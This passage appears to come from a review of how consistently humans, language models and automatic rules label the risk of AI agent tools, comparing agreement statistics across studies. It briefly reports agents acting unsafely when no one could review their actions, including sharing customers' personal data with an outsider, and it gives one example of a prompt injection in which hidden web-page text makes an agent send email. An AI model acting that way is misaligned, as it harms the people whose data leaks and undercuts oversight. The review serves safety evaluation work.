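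Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 moved to a different band, 27 higher and 24 lower. The researchers had picked flaws likely to be hard to score, including two that some participants didn't consider real vulnerabilities. Even so, settled differences in how analysts interpret the rules can't fully explain their disagreement, because many of them didn't apply the same interpretation twice.

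These were experienced users, but few had formal training. Only 11 had taken the official course on version 3.1, and about 30% had never read the documentation. Neither years of experience nor taking a course had a detectable effect on accuracy, though so few people had taken a course that the study could easily have missed its effect. People who consulted the documentation while scoring were more accurate, as were people who correctly answered questions about its contents.

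All these participants used the same scoring system. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with three other systems, including one that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and reports kappas between −0.01 and 0.01. The systems measure different things, so these low kappas don't show disagreement between raters. But two security teams that both ask for "high-priority" flaws could get almost unrelated lists if they use different systems.

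### What improved the ratings

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement among raters using a later version of CVSS in *Beyond the Mandate*. Eight raters each assessed 15 of 25 threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. For each threat, they answered 11 CVSS questions and ten about the agent, and the researchers calculated the severity band from the answers. Pairs of raters reached the same band 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80.

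The raters may have agreed more because they practised on two examples first, because the researchers specified how the payment system was set up for each threat so nobody had to imagine it, and because CVSS 4.0 no longer has the Scope metric. All eight raters worked under the same conditions, so the study can't show which of these mattered. Bands also hide some disagreement, because two raters can answer several questions differently and still end up in the same band. With only 25 threats, the 95% interval for alpha runs from 0.52, low enough to discard under Krippendorff's convention, to 0.98, which is near-perfect agreement.

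The number of inputs may matter less than having a fixed rule for combining them. Aviv and colleagues asked 21 questions, while the exposure checklist needs four pieces of information. In both cases the rater answers specific questions and a formula or rule turns the answers into a rating. Arnold, Stenzel and Ramachandran argue in *Approaches to Improving Professional Judgment Accuracy* that people are inconsistent when they combine complex information in their heads, and that irrelevant details distract them. They cite the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up ratings of five signs and predicted the need for medical help better than individual experts did. Relevant information still matters, though, since the hygienists in the training study became more accurate as they saw more measurements.

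Feedback may also improve ratings, but the evidence is less direct because none of these experiments tested it separately. Hygienists often take only a few measurements, which can mislead them. If a quarter of exposures exceed the limit, three measurements will all fall below it 42% of the time (0.75³). A hygienist who had called the exposure acceptable would then wrongly conclude that the rating was right, and might rate the next workplace the same way.

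Arnold and Ramachandran proposed 80% accuracy as a first target for hygienists who rate exposure without measurements. A checklist roughly doubled accuracy, but its users still chose the right category only 63% of the time.

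## Studies in which people and models labelled the same tools

Researchers have run few experiments like these on agent tools. Two studies from August 2026 come closest, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, three people labelled the same 120 tools and agreed almost perfectly. In the other, a human expert checked a sample of risk levels that came mostly from language models, and chose the same level for only 60% of the tools. In both studies, researchers needed the labels to build something else and checked them along the way. Neither study was designed to isolate what makes raters agree, and the two differ in several ways.

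### Three people describe 120 tools

Ting Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers for the paper *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan wanted people without a software background to be able to set rules such as "ask me before spending money", which only works if someone has recorded which tools can spend money. In a later experiment with 113 people, Yan compared such rules with two other ways of giving permission.

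A language model helped to organise the collection, but people supplied the labels. Yan picked 120 tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and three people labelled every tool independently from its metadata. They recorded three things:

| What the raters recorded | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| What the tool can do (more than one label allowed) | Read or search, create, modify or manage, delete, send, spend, execute, control something physical, handle credentials or identity, other |
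| What sensitive data it handles | Health, credentials or identity, financial, location, personal communication |
| What it can affect | Only the user's own environment, or also other people, money or the physical world |

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for what the tool can do, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for the other two. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.80. The alpha depends partly on how much credit the calculation gives when two raters share only some action labels.

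Raters using this scheme don't have to judge how dangerous a tool is. `delete_table` and a tool that discards duplicate notes both get the label "delete", even though the first could ruin a business and the second would do little harm. In Yan's system, the user makes that judgement by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence. The raters may have agreed so well partly because they didn't have to make this contentious decision.

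The raters also labelled the strongest capabilities that the metadata indicated. This rule prevents many disagreements, because raters don't have to imagine how people usually use a tool. For example, `run_shell` is labelled as able to execute commands whether an agent mostly uses it to list files or to wipe disks. `read_calendar` clearly reads data, but a list of appointments can reveal someone's health, location or private conversations, and raters would still have to decide which of these to record.

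### How closely a model reproduced the labels

Labelling tools by hand is slow, so Yan built a classifier from a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, and gave it the same category definitions as the human raters. Yan used 20 of the 120 tools to refine the instructions, then tested the classifier on the other 100 without changing the instructions again. It chose the same main action as the raters for 90 of those tools, and exactly the same set of action labels for 69. For the 21 tools where only the main action matched, it missed a secondary action or added one that the raters had not chosen. It agreed with the raters on sensitive data for 77.8% of the tools and on what a tool can affect for 86.9%.

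The classifier did better on the 20 tools that Yan had used to refine it. Its action labels matched exactly for 18 of those tools (90%) and for 69 of the other 100 (69%), or 87 of 120 overall. Part of the gap could be luck, because the first group is so small, but a company that tests a classifier on the examples it used to write the instructions should expect the test to overstate the classifier's accuracy.

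Yan also compared the classifier with simpler methods on all 120 tools:

| Method | Exact set of action labels | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with definitions | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Looking for action words in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Sorting into read, write or admin, then expanding to action labels | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

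Looking for action words identifies a tool's main action fairly well, because a name like `delete_table` includes it. This method does much worse on the full set of labels, which would require a rater to notice, for example, that a tool for changing a booking also takes a payment.

A classifier can also label the same tool differently from one run to the next. Yan ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools and ten clear ones. Its action labels changed on five of the difficult tools, its sensitive-data labels on four, and its labels for what the tool affects on five. The labels for the clear tools never changed. Because Yan deliberately chose extreme cases, these figures don't give an overall error rate, but they do show the instability is concentrated in hard cases. The software that uses the classifier stores the labels it gets when it discovers a tool, so two people who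 install the software could have different rules applied to the same difficult tool with no sign of the difference.

To measure the effect of these mistakes, Yan simulated a user who bans one category of action, such as deleting, and repeated this for each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools that they should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools that they should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the missed share to 11% but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The gain was small because the classifier's confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools. It stayed above the threshold for some tools on which the classifier's answer kept changing.

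In these tests, a mistake is a label that differs from the three people's consensus, so if a misleading description had fooled both the people and the classifier, the classifier's wrong label would have counted as correct.

### Three models rate 6,108 tools

In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Dong and colleagues asked their raters to make the judgement that Yan had left to the user. The researchers were building software that chooses which tools to show an agent, and they wanted it to avoid offering dangerous tools when safer ones would do. They therefore needed one danger level for every tool in two existing collections, UltraTool and Seal-Tools. The table gives the rubric and the share of tools at each level.

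| Level | Rubric | UltraTool (2,032 tools) | Seal-Tools (4,076 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Safe | Read-only, with no side effects or sensitive access | 47.1% | 68.9% |
| L2 Low | Minor reversible actions, or access to personal data that is not sensitive | 39.3% | 29.4% |
| L3 Medium | Access to sensitive data, or lasting changes | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| L4 High | Irreversible actions, security controls or system-level permissions | 5.7% | 0.5% |
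| L5 Critical | Large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) each chose a level based on the tool's name and description. The prompt told them to consider the scope of the impact, whether the action is reversible and how sensitive the data are, and to reply with a single number. Li and colleagues write that the models followed the rubric, but the prompt they published defines only the ends of the scale, as "Safe" and "Critical". If the models were given no other definitions, each had to interpret the middle levels without guidance.

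| Votes of the three models | UltraTool | Seal-Tools |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 928 (45.7%) | 3,440 (84.4%) |
| One level apart | 767 (37.7%) | 196 (4.8%) |
| Two or more levels apart | 337 (16.6%) | 440 (10.8%) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.523 | 0.856 |

Under the usual convention for alpha, a researcher would discard the UltraTool ratings and rely on the Seal-Tools ones. Li and colleagues also report alphas of 0.707 and 0.901 for the tools where the models differed by at most one level. Those figures are weak evidence of consistency, because leaving out the largest disagreements raises almost any measure of agreement.

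The Seal-Tools ratings are less consistent than their alpha of 0.856 suggests. The models nearly always agreed, but they disagreed on 636 tools, and on 440 of those their ratings were at least two levels apart.

Li and colleagues kept the label when the models were unanimous and took the middle vote when the models were one level apart. They reviewed the remaining 777 tools themselves, about one in eight of the total.

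### An expert checks 150 of the labels

To test the finished labels, a researcher with expertise in agents and tool use rated 150 tools chosen at random, without seeing the existing labels. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 90 tools (60%) and were within one level of each other for 116 (77.3%). Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.362.

Even 60% overstates how informative the match is, because most tools in the two collections are at L1. Someone who labelled every tool L1 would match about 62% of the final labels and be within one level for about 94%. The expert did better than that when measured by kappa, which would be zero for someone who always gives the same answer.

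The size of the disagreements suggests that the raters differed over more than where to place the boundaries between levels. Raters who share an understanding but place the boundaries differently should mostly be one level apart on an ordered scale, as the two neurologists in the multiple sclerosis example were. Here the expert was one level away on 26 tools and two or more levels away on 34. Li and colleagues report that the large disagreements were mainly over tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, and that the expert rated these tools as riskier.

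The rubric may help to explain the jumps, because a tool that only reads belongs in L1 if its data are not sensitive and in L3 if they are. Given the description "retrieves customer information", one rater can reasonably picture opening hours and delivery preferences, and another can picture bank details. Their labels then differ by two levels because the description omits how sensitive the data are. The two teams that argued about `read_calendar` in the earlier example had the same problem.

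Agreement among all three models was not a reliable sign that the expert would agree either. The models disagreed with each other on 28% of all the tools, which would be about 43 in a random sample of 150. The expert disagreed with 60 labels, so even if those included all 43, around 17 would have been labels on which the three models agreed.

The labels affect which tools the software lists together, because its stricter mode is designed to include at most one tool of L3 or above in each list of five. Several tools that read medical records can appear in the same list if they are labelled L2, but not if they are labelled L3. Li and colleagues also used the same labels to train the software and to measure how well it avoids risky tools. If the labels understate the danger of tools that read personal data, the software probably will too, and its test scores won't show the problem.

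The audit provides very little evidence about the most dangerous tools. Only 2.3% of the tools have a final label of L4 or L5, so a random sample of 150 would contain three or four of them. A company that mainly cares whether raters recognise a tool that can wipe a server would need a sample with many more such tools.

### Describing an action and judging its danger

The most obvious explanation for the gap between the two studies is that Yan's raters described tools, while Li and colleagues' raters judged how dangerous they were. Yan asked separately about actions, data and effects. Li and colleagues asked for a single numerical danger level that combines scope, reversibility and sensitivity, with no rule for weighing a reversible action on very sensitive data against an irreversible one on trivial data. If two raters are unsure whether a tool's data are sensitive, they can still agree in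 Yan's scheme that it reads data and affects nobody else. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the same doubt can lead them to choose different danger levels.

That fits the experiments on workplace exposure, where people did better when fixed rules combined the inputs for them. But other evidence shows that people can also agree closely on severity. In *SkillSelect-Serve*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agent "skills". An agent loads these packages of instructions for a particular kind of task, and they often include code templates and a list of required tools. Two graduate annotators independently placed 120 skills on a four-level risk scale. They chose the same level for 114 of them and were never more than one level apart, with a kappa of 0.927. This agreement is as good as any that Yan's raters achieved, and the task looks much more like the one Li and colleagues set.

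In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues asked one independent rater to sort 150 tools into "read", "write" and "administer" and to give each tool a privilege cost from 1 to 10. This score combined how much authority the tool has, how widely it acts, how long its effects last, how sensitive its data are and whether it bypasses checks. The rater agreed with the existing classes for 82% of the tools (kappa 0.70). The privilege scores differed by 1.14 points on average, and 88% were within two points of each other.

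These two results aren't comparable. A rater who gives a tool 5 out of 10 is within two points of anyone who gives it between 3 and 7, which is half the scale. Parkinson and colleagues don't give a chance-corrected figure for cost, so we can't tell whether their rater was less consistent at judging than at describing.

The table summarizes the main results. The first and fourth rows compare people with people, the second compares models with models, and the others compare people with labels that came wholly or mostly from models.

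| Study | What the raters assigned | Who agreed with whom | Exact agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Kinds of action | Three people | – | 0.88 (alpha) |
| Li and colleagues | Five danger levels | Three models | 46% on UltraTool, 84% on Seal-Tools | 0.52 and 0.86 (alpha) |
| Li and colleagues | Five danger levels | One expert and the final labels | 60% | 0.36 (quadratically weighted kappa) |
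| Zheng and colleagues | Four risk levels | Two people | 95% | 0.93 (kappa) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Four risk levels | The two people's consensus and a model | 71% | 0.57 (kappa) |
| Parkinson and colleagues | Read, write or administer | One person and labels drafted by a model | 82% | 0.70 (kappa) |

Asking for a description instead of a judgement probably helps, but it can't be the only thing that matters, because the fourth row differs from the third.

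Even deciding whether a tool is destructive can require judgement. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) studied how MCP servers and the applications that use them handle approval for destructive tools, and included a human audit of 60 tools. The audit produced five disagreements about whether a tool was destructive, all about actions that the annotators considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Renaming overwrites the old name, so whether it counts as destructive depends on whether a rater takes the word to mean losing the old value or causing lasting damage. Excluding such actions would remove about 12% of the tools that the study counts as destructive.

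### Clearer descriptions

Li and colleagues say agreement was lower on UltraTool because its tools are more varied and their descriptions are often more abstract. Seal-Tools describes its tools in a more standard format, like API documentation. The comparison between the two collections is the best controlled in any of these studies, because the same three models used the same prompt on both.

Seal-Tools has a higher alpha than UltraTool, and the mix of danger levels can't easily explain the difference. More than 98% of the tools in Seal-Tools are at L1 or L2, compared with 86% in UltraTool, and a more lopsided mix usually lowers alpha.

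But the difference may have arisen because Seal-Tools has more tools with obvious effects, rather than because of its descriptions. It is also a "self-instruct" dataset, meaning that a language model helped generate it, and models may be especially likely to read such descriptions in the same way. To separate these explanations, someone would have to rewrite the descriptions of the same tools and collect new ratings.

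Other differences between the studies also probably made some sets of tools easier to label than others. Yan's raters saw the format of each tool's inputs as well as its name and description, while Li and colleagues' raters did not. Input names such as `account_number` or `delete_permanently` can clarify what a tool does when its description is vague. The tools that Parkinson and colleagues used came from a benchmark for testing whether agents pick overly powerful tools, and the descriptions of the powerful ones tend to make their power obvious. One tool changes an employee's manager "using master system credentials", and another does so by editing the database directly and "bypassing API validations". Even so, the rater in that study disagreed with 27 of the 150 labels.

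### People and models

People may agree with each other more than models do, and the results from Zheng and colleagues support this. Their two annotators agreed on 95% of the skills, while the two models agreed on 71.7%. The annotators' consensus matched the labels from the model used for the full collection on 70.8% of the skills, and the labels from a more powerful model on 66.7%, so the models disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with the people.

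The people's consensus and the main model's labels were within one level of each other for 93.3% of the skills and further apart for the other eight, although Zheng and colleagues describe the disagreements between people and models as one-level boundary cases. The people rated six skills as high-risk, and the model rated all six as medium. A company that blocked only high-risk skills and relied on the model would have allowed all six. Zheng and colleagues still consider this result reassuring, because the model didn't mistake a high-risk skill for a harmless one.

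Models sometimes do better. On Seal-Tools, three of them reached an alpha close to the one for Yan's three people. In a check Yan ran before testing the classifier, a language model working independently matched the people's main action label on 95.8% of the 120 tools. Safety benchmarks that score what an agent did on a particular occasion also report close matches. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) found that human and automatic scores for the safety of an agent's tool calls were within one point of each other in 96.7% of comparisons. But the scale runs only from 0 to 3, so two raters choosing at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time. The raters could also see the results of the calls they were scoring.

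The direction of the disagreements may matter more than their number. In each study, people judged the tools to be riskier than the models' labels indicated. Li and colleagues' expert took a more cautious view of vague access to data than the final labels reflected. Parkinson and colleagues' rater chose "administer" for 20 tools whose existing labels, drafted by a model, were "write". Zheng and colleagues' annotators gave the six skills they considered high-risk a higher rating than the models' labels did.

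Models rated tools as less risky than people did in three studies, but these had only four human raters in total, so the pattern could easily be an accident of who took part. For the five disputed tools in *When Neither Side Confirms*, the human annotators were more lenient. Still, rating a tool too low is more worrying than rating it too high, because the tool then runs without approval and nobody has a reason to look at the label again. A rating that is too high leads to an unnecessary approval request, which someone may complain about.

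Simple word searches instead overstate risk. Zheng and colleagues found that a keyword method matched their more powerful model's risk levels on only 34.2% of the skills and greatly exaggerated the number of high-risk ones, because it flagged harmless uses of words like "token".

### Which tools the raters saw

The studies also chose their tools differently, which affects both the difficulty of the task and the agreement statistics. Li and colleagues' expert rated a random sample, in which nearly all the tools were at the two lowest levels. Yan deliberately chose difficult and high-stakes tools, plus some for calibration. Difficult tools should lower agreement, but including many tools that delete, send or spend also spreads the labels more evenly, which makes a high kappa or alpha easier to get.

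The benchmark that Parkinson and colleagues used gives the agent six tools for each task, three ordinary and three more powerful than the task requires. Powerful tools therefore make up half of the collection, a much larger share than in most real catalogues, so Parkinson and colleagues' kappa of 0.70 would not be directly comparable with Li and colleagues' 0.362 even if the raters had been equally skilled. Zheng and colleagues also drew a stratified sample, choosing skills from several groups instead of purely at random.

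These samples include only tools that someone has found. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, two coders went through 40 code repositories and listed every MCP tool they could find. They found 1,519, of which 319 were destructive. The study's automated scan found only 188 of those 319 and flagged only 54 as destructive. It missed many of the others because developers had registered them in unusual ways, for example by generating them from a table. Two people can agree on every tool in a catalogue built by such a scan while most of the destructive tools still have no warning.

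### Raters who share an interpretation

Raters who learned the task together may agree because they share habits that aren't in the written rules. Zheng and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect this. The same two annotators also judged the relevance of ten skills to each of 30 requests, and they matched each other on 97.7% of the 300 judgements. Their consensus matched a model's judgements on 64%. In 100 of the 108 disagreements with the model, the people gave the higher rating. Carelessness can't explain such a one-sided gap. The two people seem to have shared an idea of what "relevant" meant that differed from the model's, and they may have shared an idea of "risky" too.

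The two people's labels may still be right, but their 95% agreement doesn't show that two strangers who read the same guideline would agree as often. The same doubt applies to Yan's three raters. They worked independently and had written definitions, but Yan says little about who they were or how they prepared. If they had discussed practice examples beforehand, their alpha of 0.88 would partly reflect those discussions.

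Parkinson and colleagues came closer to testing the written rules alone. One of them checked a random sample of the model's draft labels, and they used the disagreements to clarify the rubric. Someone who had taken no other part in the study then applied the finished rubric to a different sample, which is roughly what happens when a company adopts a taxonomy that other people wrote. Most of the disagreements in this second check were about the boundary between "write" and "administer", which was still unclear in the revised rubric.

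## Risk labels on tools already in use

Outside these studies, a tool usually gets its risk label from a single source, such as its developer, a language model or a list of keywords. Agreement can't be measured without a second rater, so the evidence about these labels comes from their definitions, occasional checks and cases where two labels conflict.

### Hints from a tool's own developer

Since March 2025, MCP has let developers attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The Model Context Protocol schema defines them as follows:

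| Hint | Meaning if true | Default if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (if false, it only adds things) | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

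The defaults are deliberately cautious. The Model Context Protocol specification's example tool, `get_weather`, has no hints, so an application that follows the defaults has to treat a weather lookup as possibly destructive.

Applications must not rely on hints from a server they don't trust. When the maintainers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how an application could use a hint it couldn't trust. They compromised by letting each application decide how much weight to give a hint, based on what it knows about the server. A company can reasonably rely on hints for tools its own staff wrote. But a stranger who publishes and labels a tool benefits when people approve it without questions. Chemical companies that classify their own products have a similar conflict of interest, but EU law requires them to submit a classification, while MCP hints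 are optional.

Many developers leave these hints out. The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in March 2026 that coverage was uneven and that applications differed in how strictly they followed the defaults, but they gave no percentages. Even MCP's official example server had hints on only one of its 18 tools, according to *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), a proposal to add the rest. The maintainers accepted the proposal in May 2026, almost 14 months after they introduced hints.

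Neither source measures how often the hints are correct. The maintainers also report that no MCP application shows the hints in its approval prompts, so users are unlikely to catch many errors. The closest thing to a widely used filter is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users turn on.

Honest developers can also disagree about how to set a hint. The maintainers point out that "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's computer. Two developers could therefore give the same internal search tool opposite values for `openWorldHint`.

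### How people checked Stein's labels

Stein had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify all 177,436 tools in his census of public tools rather than relying on developers' hints, so every label came from the same model with the same instructions. It classified 51% as perception tools, 13% as reasoning tools and 36% as action tools.

To check the model, Stein recruited 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning. Each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers.

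| What they classified | Match between people and the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Type of tool within that group, if the group matched | 85% | 0.5 |
| Kind of work the tool supports (12 options) | 74% | 0.57 |
| Constrained or open environment | 72% | 0.3 |
| How directly a server can make payments | 83% | 0.42 |

Stein doesn't make clear whether each kappa measures agreement among the people or between the people and the model. The difference probably matters little for the first row. Given the share of tools in each group, two raters would match by chance about 40% of the time, so an 81% match corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68.

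The second row overstates agreement because it leaves out tools that the person and the model put in different groups. They agreed on both group and type for only about 69% of all tools (0.81 × 0.85).

The weakest result is for the environment a server gives access to, which might be constrained, such as a single company's service, or open, such as the whole web. The people matched the model's label on 72% of servers. Answering "constrained" every time would have matched it on about 79%, because the model classed only about a fifth of servers as open. That level of agreement makes the labels a poor basis for deciding which servers need extra supervision, although they may be good enough for estimating broad trends, which was Stein's purpose.

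### Stakes borrowed from an occupation

Stein estimates a tool's stakes from the occupation it is most closely tied to. The model first matches the tool to one of 12 broad kinds of work, then to a narrower cluster, and finally to one of 18,796 tasks in a US government database. Each task belongs to an occupation, and the tool gets that occupation's score from the survey of workers described earlier. A score below 50 means low stakes, 50 to 75 means medium, and above 75 means high.

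The human reviewers checked the broad kind of work, but the stakes depend on the specific task. Stein says the model's choices are less reliable at the task level, where a second language model agreed with the first on fewer than 70% of tools. He also calls the absolute values of the survey scores "meaningless and imprecise", which makes it hard to justify fixed cut-offs at 50 and 75.

Even with perfect matching, this method would hide differences between tools that support the same occupation. A systems administrator might use one tool to check whether a backup exists and another to delete it, and both would get the same score. Stein classes systems administration as medium-stakes, so a tool that deletes databases would probably be rated medium too, even though one such deletion caused the PocketOS outage.

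The method can also overstate the stakes. Stein notes that tools for high-stakes occupations usually support those occupations' less consequential tasks. For example, he found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

Some results are surprising. Stein's example of a low-stakes server grades students in bulk, while his high-stakes examples include one that sends email and manages permissions in Google Workspace. A student might reasonably think a wrong grade matters more than most emails. Because the survey covers workers' decisions, it doesn't measure how much damage a mistaken tool call could do or whether anyone could undo it.

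### Tiers based on keywords

A keyword list is cheaper than a language model or human raters. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used a keyword list to sort 968 tools from a collection published by the chip company NVIDIA.

| Tier | Meaning | Tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Looking things up | 920 | Search, financial data |
| Medium | Limited writing or creation | 27 | `write_file`, `run-code`, `create_room` |
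| High | Logging in, contacting people or running dangerous commands | 21 | `sendemail`, `deleteaccount`, `python_exec` |

The medium tier contains `run-code`, while the high tier contains `python_exec` and `exec`. Judging by their names, all three run whatever code the agent supplies. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as `run-code` working only in an isolated environment, but it isn't clear from the name. If there isn't, a policy that requires approval only for high-tier tools would let an agent use `run-code` to run code unattended that would need approval with the other two.

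Tatsat and Shater call their scheme heuristic and don't present it as a general standard. They needed the tiers to train a monitor that uses a language model's internal activity to predict how risky its next tool call will be. For one model, the monitor matched the keyword tier on 90.3% of calls, but 88.8% of those calls were in the low tier, so a monitor that always predicted "low" would have done almost as well. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.57. A less interpretable version of the monitor matched 94%.

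Tatsat and Shater used a similar method to assign tiers to tools from a different benchmark, and the monitors matched only 44% to 53% of those tiers. Tatsat and Shater suggest that risk labels transfer poorly because the labels depend on how someone maps one set of tools onto another. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the tiers were right, since the monitors learned what "high risk" means from the keyword labels.

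### When one high score decides the tier

Some schemes rate a whole agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) has the user score an agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, including how sensitive its data are, which systems it reaches and whether its actions are reversible. The framework averages the scores, but a single 3 or full autonomy puts the agent in the high tier regardless of the other scores.

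In Liu and colleagues' illustrative scores, a typical tool-using agent has two 3s and an average of 2.08, which puts it in the high tier. A decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is also in the high tier because it handles regulated data. Liu and colleagues argue that low scores elsewhere shouldn't cancel out a serious danger. This is sensible because a lack of long-term memory doesn't make an agent that can leak medical records any safer.

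They also say that the average helps separate the low and medium tiers, but under their rules it never affects the result. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, so the average must be 1. If any score is 2 and none is 3, the agent is medium-risk whatever the average.

The rule also lets a single mistake change an agent's tier. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, and a rater has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each dimension. If the mistakes are independent, the rater will put the agent in the high tier 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). Ratings of agents that deserve several 3s are more stable, because a rater can miss one and still choose the right tier.

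Many agents probably qualify for a 3, the top risk tier, under the written rules, because any agent that reaches an outside company's system gets that rating. Even an agent that only fetched weather forecasts from another company would be rated high-risk. If nearly every agent with outside tools is in the top tier, raters will agree easily, but the tier won't help a company decide which agents to examine first.

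Liu and colleagues seem to have misapplied their own rubric. They define transaction agents as agents that can execute financial or commercial actions, and the rubric assigns a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Yet in their example, they give a transaction agent a 1 on that dimension, the score for agents that only read or advise. A 3 would have put the agent in the high tier instead of the medium tier. They acknowledge that users may interpret the dimensions differently and reach different results.

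### The same five tools under each scheme

The table applies these schemes to the five office tools introduced at the start. An asterisk marks a label worked out for this report from the scheme's published rules. The schemes' creators gave the other labels to tools that do the same or nearly the same thing. The ARC column assumes an agent with only the tool being labeled, limited autonomy and no backups.

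| Tool | MCP hint | Stein's group | Stein's stakes | Keyword tier | ARC tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_calendar` | Read-only* | Perception* | Depends on the occupation* | Low* | Medium or high* |
| `write_file` | Destructive* | Action | Medium | Medium | High* |
| `send_email` | Not destructive* | Action | High | High | High* |
| `delete_table` | Destructive* | Action* | Medium* | High* | High* |
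| `run_shell` | Destructive* | Action | Depends on the occupation* | High | High* |

The labels for `send_email` can all be true, even though they seem to conflict. Sending a message adds something without deleting or overwriting anything, so it isn't destructive under MCP's definition. Tatsat and Shater put it in the high tier because it contacts people outside the system. A company that asks for approval only before destructive calls would let the agent email confidential files to a stranger without approval, even though the tool's hint was correct.

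The labels for `delete_table` differ for a similar reason. Stein's medium score describes the work of a systems administrator, while the MCP hint describes what the tool does to data. The label for `read_calendar` depends on what the calendar contains, which isn't clear from the tool's name. Under ARC, an agent that reads ordinary confidential appointments is medium-risk, but one that reads regulated health information is high-risk.

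Other conflicts are between labels for the same property, so at least one label must be wrong. Suppose a tool called `update_address` replaces a customer's old address with a new one. Under MCP's schema, `destructiveHint` can be false only if a tool makes purely additive changes, so this tool's hint should be true. But Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, a guide for developers who build MCP servers with the Nuxt web framework, recommends setting the hint to false for tools that update existing data. PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for MCP servers, explains the hint as meaning "irreversible", so under its definition the correct value depends on whether anyone kept the old address.

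An application that receives `destructiveHint: false` cannot determine which of these definitions the developer used. Differing definitions probably also caused the disputes over renaming a project in *When Neither Side Confirms*.

### Automatic rules that are consistent and wrong

A fixed keyword rule always gives the same name the same tier, so two companies that run the same rule on the same catalogue will agree on every tool. Their kappa will be 1 as long as the catalogue contains more than one tier. This perfect reliability only shows that the software works the same way twice. If a developer renamed `delete_table` to `tidy_table`, the tool would be just as dangerous, but a rule that looks for the word "delete" would miss it in both companies.

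MCP's defaults are an even simpler rule, because they give every tool without hints the same label. Roughly half of the tools in Stein's census only read information. If none of them had hints, applications that followed the defaults would agree on all of them, but would treat tens of thousands of harmless lookups as possibly destructive. This is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't help anyone tell harmless tools from destructive ones.

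More elaborate automatic labels can have the same weakness. PolicyLayer advertises a catalogue that classifies more than 18,000 MCP tools by their names, descriptions and input formats. It presents the catalogue as independent verification that goes beyond developers' hints, but developers also write the names, descriptions and input formats, so a false description could mislead this classifier just as it could have misled Yan's raters.

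## How the danger of a tool changes with its use

An accurate label for a tool can still be a poor guide to what happens when an agent calls it. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents notice risk, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The tool and its input, "00:00", are the same whatever the computer is running. But someone may lose unsaved work if it is running video-editing software, and a patient could die if it is running a monitor in an intensive care unit.

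Cases like this are the basis for the argument against fixed risk classes, because the danger of a tool call depends on its inputs, the data and permissions available to the agent, the other tools it can use, who gave the instruction, and whether anyone can undo the action. The table applies these factors to the five office tools.

| What differs | Tool | A call that does little harm | A call that could do serious harm |
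|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | `run_shell` | List the files in a folder | Erase the disk |
| Data and permissions | `delete_table` | The agent can reach only a test copy | The agent can reach the live database and its backups |
| Other tools | `read_calendar` | The agent has no way to send data out | The agent can also contact outside websites |
| Source of the instruction | `send_email` | The user asks the agent to send a report to an auditor | Text hidden in a web page tells the agent to do so |
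| Reversibility | `write_file` | Overwrite a file that has saved earlier versions | Overwrite the only copy |

Only the first difference is visible in the call itself. Some dangers are hard to anticipate even for someone who knows the tool well. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that runs a software-build tool. The build fails, and the error log contains API keys, which are passwords that programs use. A rater who reads "builds the project" has little reason to expect such a leak.

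Context also affects how likely an agent is to misuse a tool. Shang and colleagues changed one feature of a scenario at a time and kept the task and tools as similar as they could. When they removed the chance for anyone to review an action first, models acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases where they had previously acted safely. Increasing the number of people or things affected had the same result in 14 of 78 cases. In one scenario, models shared customers' personal data with an outsider only after the user had approved sharing in advance and become unavailable, although the data were equally sensitive in both versions.

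### Two read-only tools that leak data together

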